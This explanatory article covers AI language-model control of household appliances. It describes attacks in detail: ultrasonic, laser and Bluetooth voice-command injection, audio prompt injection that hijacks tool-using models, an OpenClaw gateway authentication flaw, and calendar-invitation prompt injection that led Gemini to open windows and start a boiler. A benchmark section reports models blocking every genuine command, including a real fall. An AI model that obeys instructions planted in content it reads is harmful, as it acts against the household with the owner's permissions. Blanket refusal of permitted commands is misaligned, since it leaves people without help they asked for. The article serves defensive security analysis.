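# Natural-Language Control of Household Devices: Unverified Instructions, Firmware and Physical Safety

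## How a sentence becomes an action in an appliance

Natural-language control of household devices means operating ovens, heaters, locks, vacuum cleaners and other machines with spoken or typed sentences. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, interprets the sentence and writes a command that other software can carry out. Google, LG Electronics and the device maker SwitchBot sell or plan products of this kind, and hobbyists build their own. An older oven required somebody to stand in the kitchen and turn a knob, but a sentence can come from the next room, from a phone in another country or from a document that the model happens to read. The machine it controls may have a heating element of two kilowatts or more. Much of the safety of these products therefore depends on how software processes the sentence before the machine acts.

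Most appliances contain a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer that often has well under a megabyte of working memory. Its stored program, called firmware, runs the hardware directly. It switches the actuators, which are the parts that act on the world, such as heaters, motors, valves and locks. A language model produces text and cannot control an actuator directly. A chain of other programs has to accept that text and pass it down before anything moves or heats up.

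### From the microphone to the heating element

When someone tells a smart speaker to "heat the oven to 180 degrees for twenty minutes", the speaker records the sound and a transcription program turns it into text. A typed message skips this stage. The main filter here is an imperfect guess about whether the speech was meant for the assistant. In its Google Home release notes, Google (2026) reported several rounds of work on ignoring background talk. Transcription alone does not establish who spoke or whether the request makes sense.

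The language model then receives the text, along with material the user does not see. Commercial services mostly keep this stage private, but *Talk with the Things* (Kalita, 2025) describes a complete system built on a small scale, with a light, a fan and a television, and publishes its prompt template. The template contains the user's words, the names of the connected devices, the current sensor readings and an instruction to reply only in a fixed format. The useful part of the reply is a tool call, a structured request such as "set_temperature, 180", which other software carries out.

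A model can only call tools that somebody has described to it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these descriptions. A device or service lists its tools and the values each one takes, and any assistant that supports the protocol can offer them to its model. Google has its own format for outside manufacturers. In the sample messages of Google's *Smart Home Oven Guide*, temperature, timer, cooking mode and starting are all separate commands. The request above therefore needs at least two messages, one to set the temperature to 180 and one to start a timer of 1,200 seconds. It may also need a start command and a cooking mode, which the model has to choose because the user never said whether to bake or roast. If the model leaves out the timer, the oven still receives an ordinary command to heat to 180 degrees, and nothing in that command would lead a later program to reject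 it.

The sample oven has a declared temperature range of 65 to 288 °C and a timer limit of 3,600 seconds. Software anywhere along the path can check a command against these limits and catch some mistakes. If the model passed on an American recipe's 350 degrees as Celsius, the number would fall outside the range. But if it passed on a recipe's 180 °C as Fahrenheit, the oven would accept the command, because 180 °F is about 82 °C, and chicken cooked at that setting would be underdone.

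The tool call goes from the model to a bridge, the software between the model and the device that translates tool calls and may check them. For an oven from an outside manufacturer, the bridge has two halves. Google's half sends the manufacturer's cloud service a message that, under Google's specification, describes the action and the devices to act on. According to Google's *Account Linking*, the message carries an access token, a string of characters that proves the user has linked an account with the manufacturer to a Google account. The token's stated purpose, in Google's *Implement an OAuth 2.0 server*, is to let the manufacturer identify the user when a command arrives. This keeps a stranger's account from controlling the oven, but the token identifies only an account, and a visitor who talks to the kitchen speaker may well be using the owner's.

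Kalita's bridge is much simpler, a short program that reads the model's reply and publishes an on or off message to the right device. When Kalita typed "I want to sleep now", the model, LLaMA 3, answered with a command to dim the light. The light was connected to a relay (an electrically operated switch), which can only turn things on and off, so the program logged "No action needed for light" and left it on. Ignoring the command was a safe way to fail in this case, but anyone who read only that line of the log would think the light already matched the request.

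At the end of the path, the oven's microcontroller receives a target of 180 and a duration. It doesn't receive the original sentence or, usually, any record of who said it. The firmware reads a temperature sensor, closes a relay when the oven is too cool and opens it when the oven is hot enough. It may also apply its own limits, and many heating appliances have a thermal cut-off that works without software. The oven then sends a report back. In Google's sample, it returns "SUCCESS" with a target of 200 °C and an actual temperature of 100 °C, so success means only that the oven accepted the command.

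Each stage discards some of the information from the previous stage, which makes faults hard to trace. In Help Net Security's *LLMs at the edge*, Chas Clawson, a technology executive at the security company Sumo Logic, recommended that operators record prompts, model outputs, rejected commands and actuator decisions in addition to the device's own log.

### Fixed phrases and free wording

Earlier assistants let people talk to appliances using two techniques, intent detection and slot filling, which King, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Thoughtful Things*, describe as the main focus of research on such interfaces. Intent detection matches an utterance to one of a list of known requests, and slot filling extracts the details. "Set the oven to 180" would match an intent such as "set temperature", with "oven" and "180" in the slots, and the assistant would run an action that an engineer had written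 for that intent. The assistant did nothing if the wording didn't match any intent on the list.

A language model accepts almost any wording. King and colleagues sort commands by how much they leave unstated: "set to 50% brightness" names the setting and the value, "make it dimmer" only hints at them, and "it's too bright" gives no order. ThinQ Claw, an agent that LG Electronics showed at the IFA trade fair in Berlin in September 2026, responds to even less explicit messages. *"I’m heading home now"—and the house starts moving* (Lim, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user sends a message that mentions no appliance, which an older phrase-matching assistant could not have acted on. The agent estimates an arrival time of about 50 minutes and offers to set the air conditioner to 26 degrees and switch on the air purifier.

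One sentence can also control several devices. Google's *Gemini for Home*, which announced the company's Gemini-based assistant, promised an end to "rigid commands" and gave the example of dimming the lights and setting the temperature in one request. By May 2026, Google was suggesting that users make a single request to set a timer for the chicken, start the vacuum cleaner and play music. In September, the assistant got better at requests that combine media with home devices, according to Android Authority's *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (2026).

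A language model need not give the oven new abilities. Google's sample oven accepts the same few commands whether a phrase list or a language model interprets the request. But with a language model, more sentences can lead to each command, including the wrong one. The old phrase list was irritating, but it also acted as an accidental filter. In March 2026 Google changed its assistant so that "turn off the kitchen" affects only the lights, which matters if the kitchen has a freezer on a smart plug.

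### Where the model runs

An ordinary appliance, even one labelled "AI", has too little memory to run a large language model. Kalita lists a minimum of 1.5 gigabytes for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and 3 gigabytes for the two-billion-parameter Gemma. A microcontroller with half a megabyte has about a three-thousandth of what TinyLlama needs. Even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer far more powerful than the chip in a kettle, Gemma took 28 to 30 seconds to handle a command in Kalita's tests, and LLaMA 3 took between two and three and a half minutes. The model therefore usually runs elsewhere, and its location determines whose computer processes the household's words, what keeps working when the internet connection fails, and where a check can be added.

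Some systems interpret the sentence in a company's cloud, and Google Home with Gemini is the clearest example. The speaker picks up the request, Google's servers interpret it, and the appliance needs little more than a network connection and firmware that accepts the resulting commands. Google added oven preheating by voice in March 2026, moved the assistant to its Gemini 3.1 model in May, and by the end of that month had opened early access to existing users in 19 countries. A change on the server can alter how an oven responds to a given sentence without any change to the oven's firmware.

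**On or through a home hub.** A hub is a box that links devices from different makers, and some hubs now also run an agent program. The program keeps track of the conversation, sends it to a language model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. Several of these products build on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that is separate from the model it uses. NVIDIA's *Run OpenClaw with a Local LLM* (2026) treats installing the agent and connecting it to a model as separate jobs.

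The $259.99 SwitchBot AI Hub runs OpenClaw. According to TWICE's *SwitchBot Launches AI Hub For Intelligent Home Control*, SwitchBot launched the hub as the world's first "local home AI agent" to support OpenClaw, and owners can reach it through as many as 50 chat apps. The hub does much of its work locally. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *SwitchBot AI Hub* describes a processor that recognises people, pets and vehicles on camera, automation rules stored on the hub, and control of devices over the home network or Bluetooth without the internet.

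The language model seems to run remotely. SwitchBot sells access to "leading large language models" through a metered subscription, and OpenClaw stops conversing and processing tasks after the free month unless the owner pays. Before launch, Jetstream's *SwitchBot AI Hub to Support OpenClaw in Late February 2026* (2026) noted that SwitchBot's setup video appeared to require a key for OpenAI's service. SwitchBot does not explicitly say that the model is remote, but a hub with its own conversational model would probably not need such a key. If the connection fails, the owner would therefore probably be unable to converse with OpenClaw, but the stored rules should still work.

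LG's version starts with the ThinQ ON hub, which went on sale in South Korea in October 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *Integrating Home Appliances and IoT Devices*). ThinQ Claw extends that hub to messaging apps. LG Electronics (2026) said it is based on the concept of OpenClaw but did not say where the language model runs. *LG Electronics "AI Home That Understands Me Even Outside the Home"* (Im, 2026) reported that the company said at a briefing that it was testing the agent through Telegram and ChatGPT for Kakao and planned to launch it at the end of the year. In one of LG's examples, the agent suggests a dinner based on a photograph of a grocery flyer and, with the user's permission, can send a cooking course to the oven.

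A microcontroller, a small chip, can run the agent program while the model runs elsewhere. The chip sends the user's text over Wi-Fi to the remote model, receives a tool call and switches its own pins, the electrical contacts to which a builder attaches lamps, motors or relays. A toy or kettle built this way looks self-contained, but it can't converse without Wi-Fi. The chip also acts as its own bridge, so no other machine stands between the model's reply and the heater unless the maker adds a separate safeguard.

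A microcontroller can hold a language model too, if the model is tiny and its job is narrow. AlphaNeural's *llmOS* is firmware for the ESP32-S3, a chip popular with hobbyists, and its model has 2.85 million parameters. For comparison, the instructions in Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* for running that agent on one's own computer use a model with 35 billion, about twelve thousand times as many. The llmOS model takes up about 3 megabytes on a memory card and a little over 1 megabyte of working memory, so it needs a version of the chip with 8 megabytes of added memory.

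The model only translates a user's request, such as "if the sensor on pin 1 goes high, turn off pin 2", into one line of a small rule language. An ordinary program on the chip then follows that line without consulting the model. At each step of the model's writing, the software removes any continuation that could not end in a valid rule, so no phrasing can produce a rule for a pin that the board lacks or one that its memory depends on. Vague requests such as "make the house warm" are refused. In the developer's own test, the model got 4 of 5,000 requests wrong.

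The guarantee covers only the form of a rule and the range of its numbers, not its physical effect. Pin 7 may switch a reading lamp or a fan heater, and the grammar does not distinguish between them. The check can also introduce errors. During development, a fault in it made sensor thresholds from 410 to 999 unreachable, so a request for 550 produced a valid rule with a threshold of 55.

### Misreadings and unauthorized commands

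That threshold is an example of software misinterpreting an honest request from someone who had every right to make it. Similar errors occur all along the path from sentence to action. Google has had to fix an assistant that confused morning and evening when it set alarms, and in Kalita's tests Gemma switched the television on for study and off for movie night.

A separate failure occurs when the software correctly interprets a command from someone who has no right to give it. The network interface of llmOS has no authentication, so it does not check who sent a command, and AlphaNeural warns that anyone on the same network can control the device. The model's 99.9 per cent accuracy does not prevent this, because it applies equally to commands from the owner and from a neighbour who knows the Wi-Fi password.

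Misread commands and unauthorized commands need different remedies. A better model or a clearer description of the tools reduces misreadings but does not stop the neighbour. Authentication, followed by authorization (deciding whether that sender may have that command carried out), can stop the neighbour but does not help an owner whose 180 arrives as Fahrenheit. The owner may notice a misreading from the assistant's reply. When Google's assistant replies "Alarm set for 9 AM", someone who wanted 9 PM can object. An intruder's command gets the same kind of reply, but the owner may not be there to hear it. In either case the oven receives only a temperature and a number of seconds, so its firmware cannot determine which kind of failure produced them.

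## Knowing who gave the command

Since the oven's firmware can't identify who asked for the heat, any check on the sender has to come earlier, in the speaker, the model or the bridge. Besides authentication (who sent the command) and authorization (whether that sender may give it), a household device has to handle intent (whether anyone meant the words as a command to the device). Intent matters here because a kitchen microphone picks up hours of talk that isn't meant for it. On a bank's website, intent is rarely in doubt, because a customer who logs in, enters an amount and presses "transfer" almost certainly wants a transfer.

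Authentication can work while authorization fails. GitLab's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) records such a flaw in OpenClaw, the agent on SwitchBot's hub. A program that connected with the valid shared credentials could request administrator rights before the owner had approved it.

### A guest, a child, an advertisement and an owner

Suppose a weekend guest asks the speaker to turn on the bedroom heater. The guest means it, and the host would almost certainly agree, but the speaker can't authenticate the guest because it has no record of their voice. Google's products accept the command anyway. Google tells owners that anyone in the home, including a guest, may be able to activate its speakers and displays, and *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes the newer assistant as available to everyone in the home as soon as the owner switches to it. Google's Guest Mode protects the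 owner's calendar and other personal results from casual questions, but it isn't designed to restrict who can control appliances. Google also notes that anyone, including a guest, can turn the mode off by voice.

A six-year-old who asks for a hot oven also means it, and the speaker may even recognise the child's voice. The request should fail at authorization, which requires a rule linking this child to this appliance. The children's features that the companies describe mostly concern content. According to Pocket-lint, the children's voice profiles that Amazon introduced in June 2021 let Alexa, its voice assistant, give a child safe answers and suggest suitable games and apps. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* advises households of more than six people to first enrol those who need specific controls, such as children or guests, but the controls it then describes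 are for music and video.

An actor in a television advertisement may well say the assistant's name clearly and follow it with a valid command, despite not belonging to the household and having no right to operate its devices. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* gives someone saying "Alexa" on the radio or television as an example of a "false wake", its term for an activation that no user wanted.

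The hardest case for any identity check is the owner talking to someone else. Suppose an owner who has just set a timer by voice turns to a partner and says, "Let's put the oven up to 220." The voice is the owner's, and the owner may set the oven to 220, so flawless voice recognition would approve the command even though the owner didn't intend to give one. Alexa+, the newer version of Amazon's assistant, creates more chances for this kind of mistake because joining it switches on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, which lets them accept further requests without a repeated wake word. Google's work on ignoring background talk is aimed at the same problem, and Android Authority reported an update that also reduced accidental activations.

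### What a wake word and a voice profile measure

A device starts sending sound for interpretation when it detects its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". According to Amazon, the speaker first compares sounds with the word's acoustic pattern, and if it finds a match, a more powerful program in Amazon's cloud checks the same audio again. Both checks test for the word, so a clear "Alexa" in a television advertisement can pass them. Unless another test identifies the broadcast, a better detector will accept the advertisement more reliably.

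Knowing a wake word doesn't show that a speaker is authorized, because millions of devices share the same few and everyone in the house says them aloud. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) observed in *DolphinAttack* that Amazon's Echo speaker accepted "Alexa" from anyone who spoke loudly and clearly enough, while Apple's Siri had to be trained by its owner and then accepted "Hey Siri" only from that person. In February of the same year, Fortune (2017) reported that no mainstream smart speaker could tell the members of a household apart.

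Both Amazon and Google now offer voice profiles. The software builds a model of the user's voice from speech samples and scores how closely later requests match it. Someone must choose how high a score counts as a match. A lenient threshold may let the owner's sister pass as the owner, while a strict one may reject an owner who has a heavy cold. Google warns that a voice similar to the user's might give access to personal results, including the ability to send email. When its software finds no match, it treats the request as a guest's and withholds those results. A similarity score also doesn't show whether the person is in the room, so a good recording of the owner can score as well as the owner does.

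The most detailed evidence on how voice matching fails is several years old. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes speaker recognition, which personalises what a device plays or reads out, from speaker authentication, which restricts what people can do. The smart speakers tested had only recognition, and it was off by default. Google Home and Alexa speakers refused to make purchases for an unfamiliar voice but let the same voice unlock a door. The researchers guessed that purchases were blocked because it was unclear whose account to bill.

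Phones and tablets did authenticate the speaker, but only for the wake word. A phone trained on a woman's voice obeyed a recording in which she said the wake word and a man said the rest. The researchers then tried 18 ready-made English voices from a text-to-speech service, and on each of the four phones and tablets at least one passed as the woman's. The test used only one woman's voice and four devices, and it is weak evidence about today's matching software. But synthetic voices have become far more convincing since then, so an attacker would no longer have to rely on a chance resemblance.

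Amazon and Google still describe voice profiles mainly as a convenience. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists uses such as calls, calendars, music and reminders. The only restriction it lists limits purchases to recognised household members, and it mentions none on locks or heaters. Google presents its equivalent, Voice Match, as a way to tell people apart and personalise responses. Some products ask for a PIN before sensitive actions, but this check is separate from the voice profile. In most homes, then, voice profiles personalise the service but don't prevent someone with an unfamiliar voice from operating the appliances.

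### Commands from outside the room

Smart speakers did not authenticate voices, so they came to depend on what Sugawara and colleagues call a "proximity-based threat model". Anyone the microphone can pick up counts as a legitimate user, and walls, locked doors and closed windows are supposed to keep everyone else out. Researchers published several attacks on that assumption between 2017 and 2022. The products they tested are now old, and the results are of historical interest.

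*DolphinAttack* (2017) sent voice commands to devices using ultrasound, which people can't hear. Slight distortion in a microphone's circuits can convert a specially prepared ultrasonic signal into ordinary speech frequencies, so the device receives a spoken command in a room that seems silent. The attack worked on seven speech systems across 16 kinds of device, although each action succeeded on only some of them. The team started a video call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi. The main limitation was range, which was under two metres for the early versions. A later group reached about 7.6 metres with an array of 61 loudspeakers. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a 2021 defence called EarArray, which detects the attack by using the fact that ultrasound fades with distance faster than audible sound.

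*Light Commands*, made public in November 2019, showed that an attacker can give a voice assistant commands without sound. The tiny microphones in phones and speakers respond to a flickering laser beam as they do to sound. Every device the team tested accepted commands this way, some at 110 metres, the longest corridor the researchers could safely use. From a bell tower, they also commanded a Google Home on a window sill 75 metres away, using no more power than a legal laser pointer. The attacker needs a clear line of sight and careful aim, so moving the speaker away from the window defeats the attack. The beam also strikes only one of a device's several microphones, while a real voice reaches all of them, but none of the tested products compared the microphones' signals before carrying out a command.

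Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, found that an Echo would obey commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker could play them by pairing a phone with the Echo over Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds inside the house and needed no PIN, or by persuading the owner to open a malicious radio service. In one author's home, the method controlled the lights in 14 of 15 attempts. In three volunteers' homes, the researchers reconnected a previously paired phone from outside and issued commands successfully every time, twice from eight metres away through two walls. Everyone in the same room as the Echo noticed the commands, but nobody in a non-adjacent room at least seven metres away did. Amazon rated the vulnerabilities medium severity.

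Two of the remedies Esposito and colleagues propose would also help with the television. A speaker could ignore wake words in audio it is playing, and software could try to distinguish a human mouth from a loudspeaker. The second would block most advertisements, but also people who speak through a voice synthesiser because of a disability. It would not stop the device from responding to an owner who is talking to a partner.

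### Sound hidden inside a recording

The older attacks delivered a spoken command by unusual means. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used no spoken command in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, a study presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They examined models that process sound directly, without first transcribing it. A user might ask such a model to summarise a meeting or identify a piece of music. The researchers altered the recording so that the model followed an instruction chosen by the attacker. The changes resembled the natural echo of a room, which made them hard for a listener to notice.

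The attacker in this scenario controls only the recording and doesn't know what the user will ask. Across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, the attack's average success rate ranged from 79 to 96 per cent on requests that the researchers had not used in preparing the audio. The rate was lower on SpeechGPT, an older model, at 15 to 42 per cent. The researchers attributed this to the small set of sound units it uses. When tested on three models able to call tools, the altered recordings made them search the web, download files and email calendar entries.

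Preparing the audio requires the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone can download these for an open model, but companies such as Google keep the weights of their main commercial models private. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether recordings made with open models would also work on commercial services built on closely related models. The recordings caused unauthorized tool use 58 per cent of the time with a Microsoft agent and 65 per cent with a Mistral agent. They also succeeded 41 per cent of the time on a larger Mistral model, for which the researchers had prepared nothing directly. The researchers sent only recordings that already worked on the open model, so a new recording would succeed less often than these percentages suggest. They also say that recordings do not transfer sufficiently between different families of models.

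Chen and colleagues supplied audio directly to the models, which had tools for searching, downloading, calendars and email. They did not test a smart speaker, phone or household appliance, so the study does not show that a video or podcast playing in the background can hijack a smart speaker, the scenario that opened Futurism's report. A call to a heater has the same form as a call to an email program, so there is little reason to expect the model to block it more often. But in a real product, the sound must also cross a room and reach a microphone, and the command must pass through a bridge. Any of these steps might stop the attack. Microsoft replied that the study tested direct interactions with the model and that developers can add further layers of protection.

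The defences the researchers tried inside the model gave mixed results. Warning the model about such attacks, with examples, reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Having the model review its own answer caught 28 per cent of the attacks. A detector that measured how much of the model's attention went to the recording and how much to the user's request caught 93 per cent of altered recordings, but only 69 per cent when the attacker knew about the detector and made the alteration less aggressive. Such a detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a household or an appliance maker using somebody else's model could not install it alone.

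A voice profile would not help here either, because the owner did ask for a summary of the recording and the owner's voice would match. The unverified instruction is inside the recording, much as it can be inside a calendar entry or a message.

### Telling a command from other speech

Identity checks can't reveal intent, so an assistant has to infer it from the scene. Language models look promising for this because a model that processes both the picture and the conversation has more evidence than a system that only detects one word. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the idea in *PromptShield Home*, a small benchmark published in August 2026. Its 19 scenarios were acted out in a home and recorded as 17 video clips and two still images. The main results cover the 17 clips, because the images only test whether a model can tell an empty room from an occupied one.

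Each clip comes with a possible action, such as switching off a light, phoning a contact or raising an emergency alert. The system must carry it out, block it or ask the user. In 14 clips the right decision is not to act. Seven of these contain speech meant for someone else, three have commands on a television or other screen, three resemble a health emergency but aren't one (such as a yoga pose that looks like a fall), and one involves occupants who want different things. The system should act in the other three clips, which contain two genuine spoken commands and one real fall.

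Because 14 of the 17 clips call for no action, a program that blocks everything gets 82 per cent right. The researchers therefore reported two separate rates. The unsafe-execution rate is the share of the 14 no-action clips in which the system acted, and the safe-completion rate is the share of the three action clips in which it did what was needed. Under both rates, asking the user counts as not acting.

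| System | Acted when it should not have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | 0 | 0 |
| Rule-based detectors (annotated) | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with scene description | 1 | 0 |
| Vision model with speech transcript | 4 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model, three versions | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Three votes from one model | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist roles | 0 | 0 |
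| One model judging between two others | 1 | 1 |

Rule-based detectors respond to a wake word, a body position or words on a screen. Zhang, Li and colleagues annotated each scenario with what a conventional detector of this kind would do, without running one. Every scenario contained a cue that would set one off, so the detectors were recorded as acting in all 14. This result follows from how the researchers wrote the scenarios and is not a measured failure rate. A real detector would miss some cues and misfire on others.

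The models did run, and they erred in the opposite direction. In the paper's results table, eight of the nine configurations carried out none of the three needed actions, and the one with a judging model carried out one. The paper's text reports zero for all nine. All nine missed the real fall. The most accurate configuration used separate copies of a model to consider who was being addressed, whether the action was safe and whether it was authorized. It blocked all 17 clips, so it did only as well as a program that never acts.

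More information did not reliably help. Adding a transcript of the speech raised the number of unsafe actions from zero to four, which the researchers attribute to transcription errors. The audio-visual model asked the user in most clips, and in one version in all 17. These questions may not reflect caution, because when the researchers repeated one version of the test five times with different random settings, the model's decision changed in 16 of the 17 clips. The plain vision model took no unsafe actions but scored 13 of 17, because the accuracy measure counts a harmless question as an error when the correct answer was to block.

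The vision model and the annotated detectors were never right about the same clip, but one or the other was right about 16 of the 17. The researchers suggest sending each decision to whichever is better suited to it, such as a motion sensor to notice a fall and a model to filter out yoga, but they did not build such a system. The 94 per cent they report assumes that it would always choose correctly, and half of the calculation uses detectors that nobody ran.

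Three action clips is also a very small sample. A model that correctly carried out half of all genuine commands would still miss all three about one time in eight. The vision model repeatedly failed to act across several runs, so chance variation between runs probably isn't the cause, but those runs used the same three clips. The models were small enough to run on a single data-centre processor, and larger commercial ones may do better. The benchmark's most useful contribution is probably its scoring. An assistant advertised as 82 per cent accurate at rejecting false commands may never carry out any command at all. If a manufacturer reports only completed commands, its assistant may also act on speech from a television.

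### The home network and the unlocked port

Some commands travel between phones, hubs and appliances over the home network rather than through a microphone, and many designs treat a device's presence on that network as a sign that the sender belongs to the household. This is weak evidence, because a connection shows only that somebody once entered the Wi-Fi password. Visitors' phones and laptops and an old television with unpatched software may all be connected. The network's records can also mix people together, since Google has told users of its Wi-Fi routers that some information about guests' devices becomes associated with the owner's account.

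The llmOS firmware has no authentication and accepts commands from anyone on the same network. OpenClaw did have authentication, but a mistake in it caused the vulnerability CVE-2026-28472. Other devices connect to OpenClaw through its gateway, a network port that accepts commands for the agent. A new device normally has to present its own identity and be paired, which requires the owner's approval. A client could skip this step if it had supplied the correct shared secret. According to OSV's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026), the faulty code let a client skip it after checking only that the client had sent a token, before establishing whether the token was valid.

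The mistake mattered most when the gateway also accepted membership of a private network as enough authorization. Some owners reach OpenClaw through Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into one private network across the internet. In that arrangement, a client already on the network could connect without a valid secret or an approved identity, because each check was written as if the other would verify the client. Depending on the version and settings, the client could then gain an operator's control of the agent.

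OpenClaw fixed the fault in version 2026.2.2. A client must now supply a valid secret to skip the identity check, and being on the Tailscale network is no longer enough. The advisory also recommends making the gateway reachable only from a trusted network and by trusted users, which is sensible but leaves the owner to decide whom on the network to trust.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. On a common ten-point severity scale, VulnCheck, the company that issued the record, scored the flaw 8.1, and the US standards institute NIST scored it 9.8, because VulnCheck rated the attack's complexity as high and NIST rated it as low. As of March 2026 the record listed no known exploitation, and a statistical forecast in November put the chance of exploitation at about 0.4 per cent. Both sources name only the OpenClaw software as affected,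 so they don't establish that any household hub shipped with the flaw.

GitLab's *GHSA-rv2q-f2h5-6xmg* (2026) describes a related flaw that let a client with the shared token, but no approved identity, trigger the processes that handle agent requests and voice transcripts. A program on the network could apparently start the voice-transcript process when nobody had spoken, bypassing any check on the sound of a voice.

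### The light switch objection

Light switches, oven knobs, thermostat dials and kettles don't check who is using them, and few people regard this as a security flaw. Guests can turn on the bathroom light without enrolling their voices, and the front door is meant to keep strangers out. Authentication can also reject people with colds and visitors who need the heating on, and a system that refuses too readily may ignore someone who has fallen. On this view, requiring proof of identity to turn on a lamp would make the home worse to live in and no safer.

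It is reasonable for a smart speaker to let any voice in the room control the lights. Anyone in the room could already use the switch, and the worst result of a false command is usually annoyance.

The comparison with a physical switch weakens as commands come from farther away. A switch works only for someone who can touch it, so access to the building limits who can use it. A voice command can come through a window or from a paired phone in the garden, and a network command can come from another country. Someone turning an oven knob can also see a chopping board left on the hob, but an owner controlling the oven remotely may not know it is there, and an intruder may not care.

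Voice control also lets one person affect many homes at once, whereas flipping a wall switch requires entering each house. One broadcast can reach every smart speaker within earshot of a television, and the malicious radio service in *Alexa versus Alexa* could command several Echo devices at once. Each command might be trivial, but one person's mistake or trick could affect many homes on the same evening.

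How much it matters who gave a command depends on the device it controls. A hall light has a bare switch, while a front door needs a key. A voice assistant that accepts both "turn on the hall light" and "unlock the front door" from an unfamiliar voice removes the protection the key provided. An oven falls between the two. Its knob never needed a key, but only because someone had to be in the kitchen to turn it.

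## Instructions hidden in messages and documents

An owner asks a smart speaker what is on the calendar this week. The voice matches the owner's profile, the account is correct, and the question is meant for the device, so every check on the sender passes. But to answer, the assistant has to read the calendar, and other people can add to it by sending invitations. If an invitation contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may carry it out along with the owner's request.

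In indirect prompt injection, someone places text in content that a model will read, such as an invitation, an email or a web page, and the model treats the text as an instruction. An impostor has to pass for the owner or get past a check, but the sender of a hostile invitation doesn't need to speak to the device, join the Wi-Fi network or know a password, because the owner starts the conversation and the model then acts with the owner's permissions.

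### Why the model can confuse a quotation with a request

A conventional calendar program stores a meeting's title in a separate field and displays it. If somebody calls a meeting "Turn on the boiler", the program only shows those words, because the code that displays titles cannot run them as commands. A language model instead receives "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (words or pieces of words), as *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) puts it. The developer's standing instructions, the owner's question and the text of the invitation all arrive in that sequence, and the model interprets them in the same way.

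Developers add labels to show who supplied each part of the text. But the labels are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes a way to measure who a model takes to be speaking. The researchers put identical passages inside five different labels and examined how the model represented them internally. When a passage's style conflicted with its label, the style had more influence on that representation. A model can therefore give an outsider's text the authority of a user's request if it reads like one, even when the software has labelled it correctly.

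A simple ban on acting on fetched text would break useful features. If an owner asks the assistant to cook the recipe in a friend's email, the owner wants it to follow the instruction "heat the oven to 180 degrees". Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on what the owner asked for, and the model has to infer that from the same input that contains the fetched text.

### The invitation that opened a window

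In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used this weakness to operate a boiler, windows and lights through Google's Gemini. They tested Gemini's web and mobile applications and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They ran all the experiments with their own accounts and on their own premises.

The attacker in their scenario has ordinary computing skills and knows the victim's email address. For the household attacks, the researchers put the instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds, so a stricter setting can keep out a stranger's invitation. The researchers thought most people would keep the default. They also listed a spouse, boss, colleague and former friend as possible attackers, and a filter for unknown senders doesn't stop them.

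The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini had a central model that planned the work and passed tasks to specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for Google Home. Google had barred the agents from starting one another, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent directly. But it returned the meeting titles, including the hostile one, to the central model, which could start any agent. The home agent did not act until the user thanked Gemini for reading out the events. Gemini then opened the windows, started the boiler or turned on the lights. All three actions went through the mobile application.

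The study covers 14 scenarios in five threat classes, most of them unrelated to appliances.

| Threat class | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Offensive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows (critical), starting the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
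| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), taking meeting details (very high), taking emails (critical), a self-spreading email (critical) |

Short-term poisoning affects one conversation, while poisoning the long-term memory also affects later ones. In tool misuse, the agent that reads the hostile text also does the damage, so an invitation can cause the calendar agent to delete other events. Automatic agent invocation brings in a different agent, which is how a calendar entry could cause a window to be operated. Automatic app invocation extends the attack to other programs on an Android phone, such as Zoom or the web browser.

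Nassi and colleagues say they demonstrated all 14 scenarios, but their evidence is more direct for some than for others. For disinformation, they relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration, and they present phishing and the self-spreading email as extensions of attacks they had carried out. They filmed the household attacks, which operated real equipment. They give no success rates, so the study shows that an invitation could open a window but not how reliably it would.

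### Scoring the open window

To rate the danger, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber threats to cars. Their method combines an attack's likelihood with its impact. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The middle column below gives the scores for opening a window, and the last column gives those the researchers expected if an assistant had their proposed safeguards.

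| Factor | As tested | With proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (doctoral-level skill in AI) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work inside) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's part | 2 (a routine question) | 2 (a routine question) |
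| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The method rates any average of 2.4 or more as "very likely", but this rating reflects how easy an attack is. None of the six factors measures whether anyone wants to open a stranger's window, so an easy attack that nobody ever attempted would also count as very likely.

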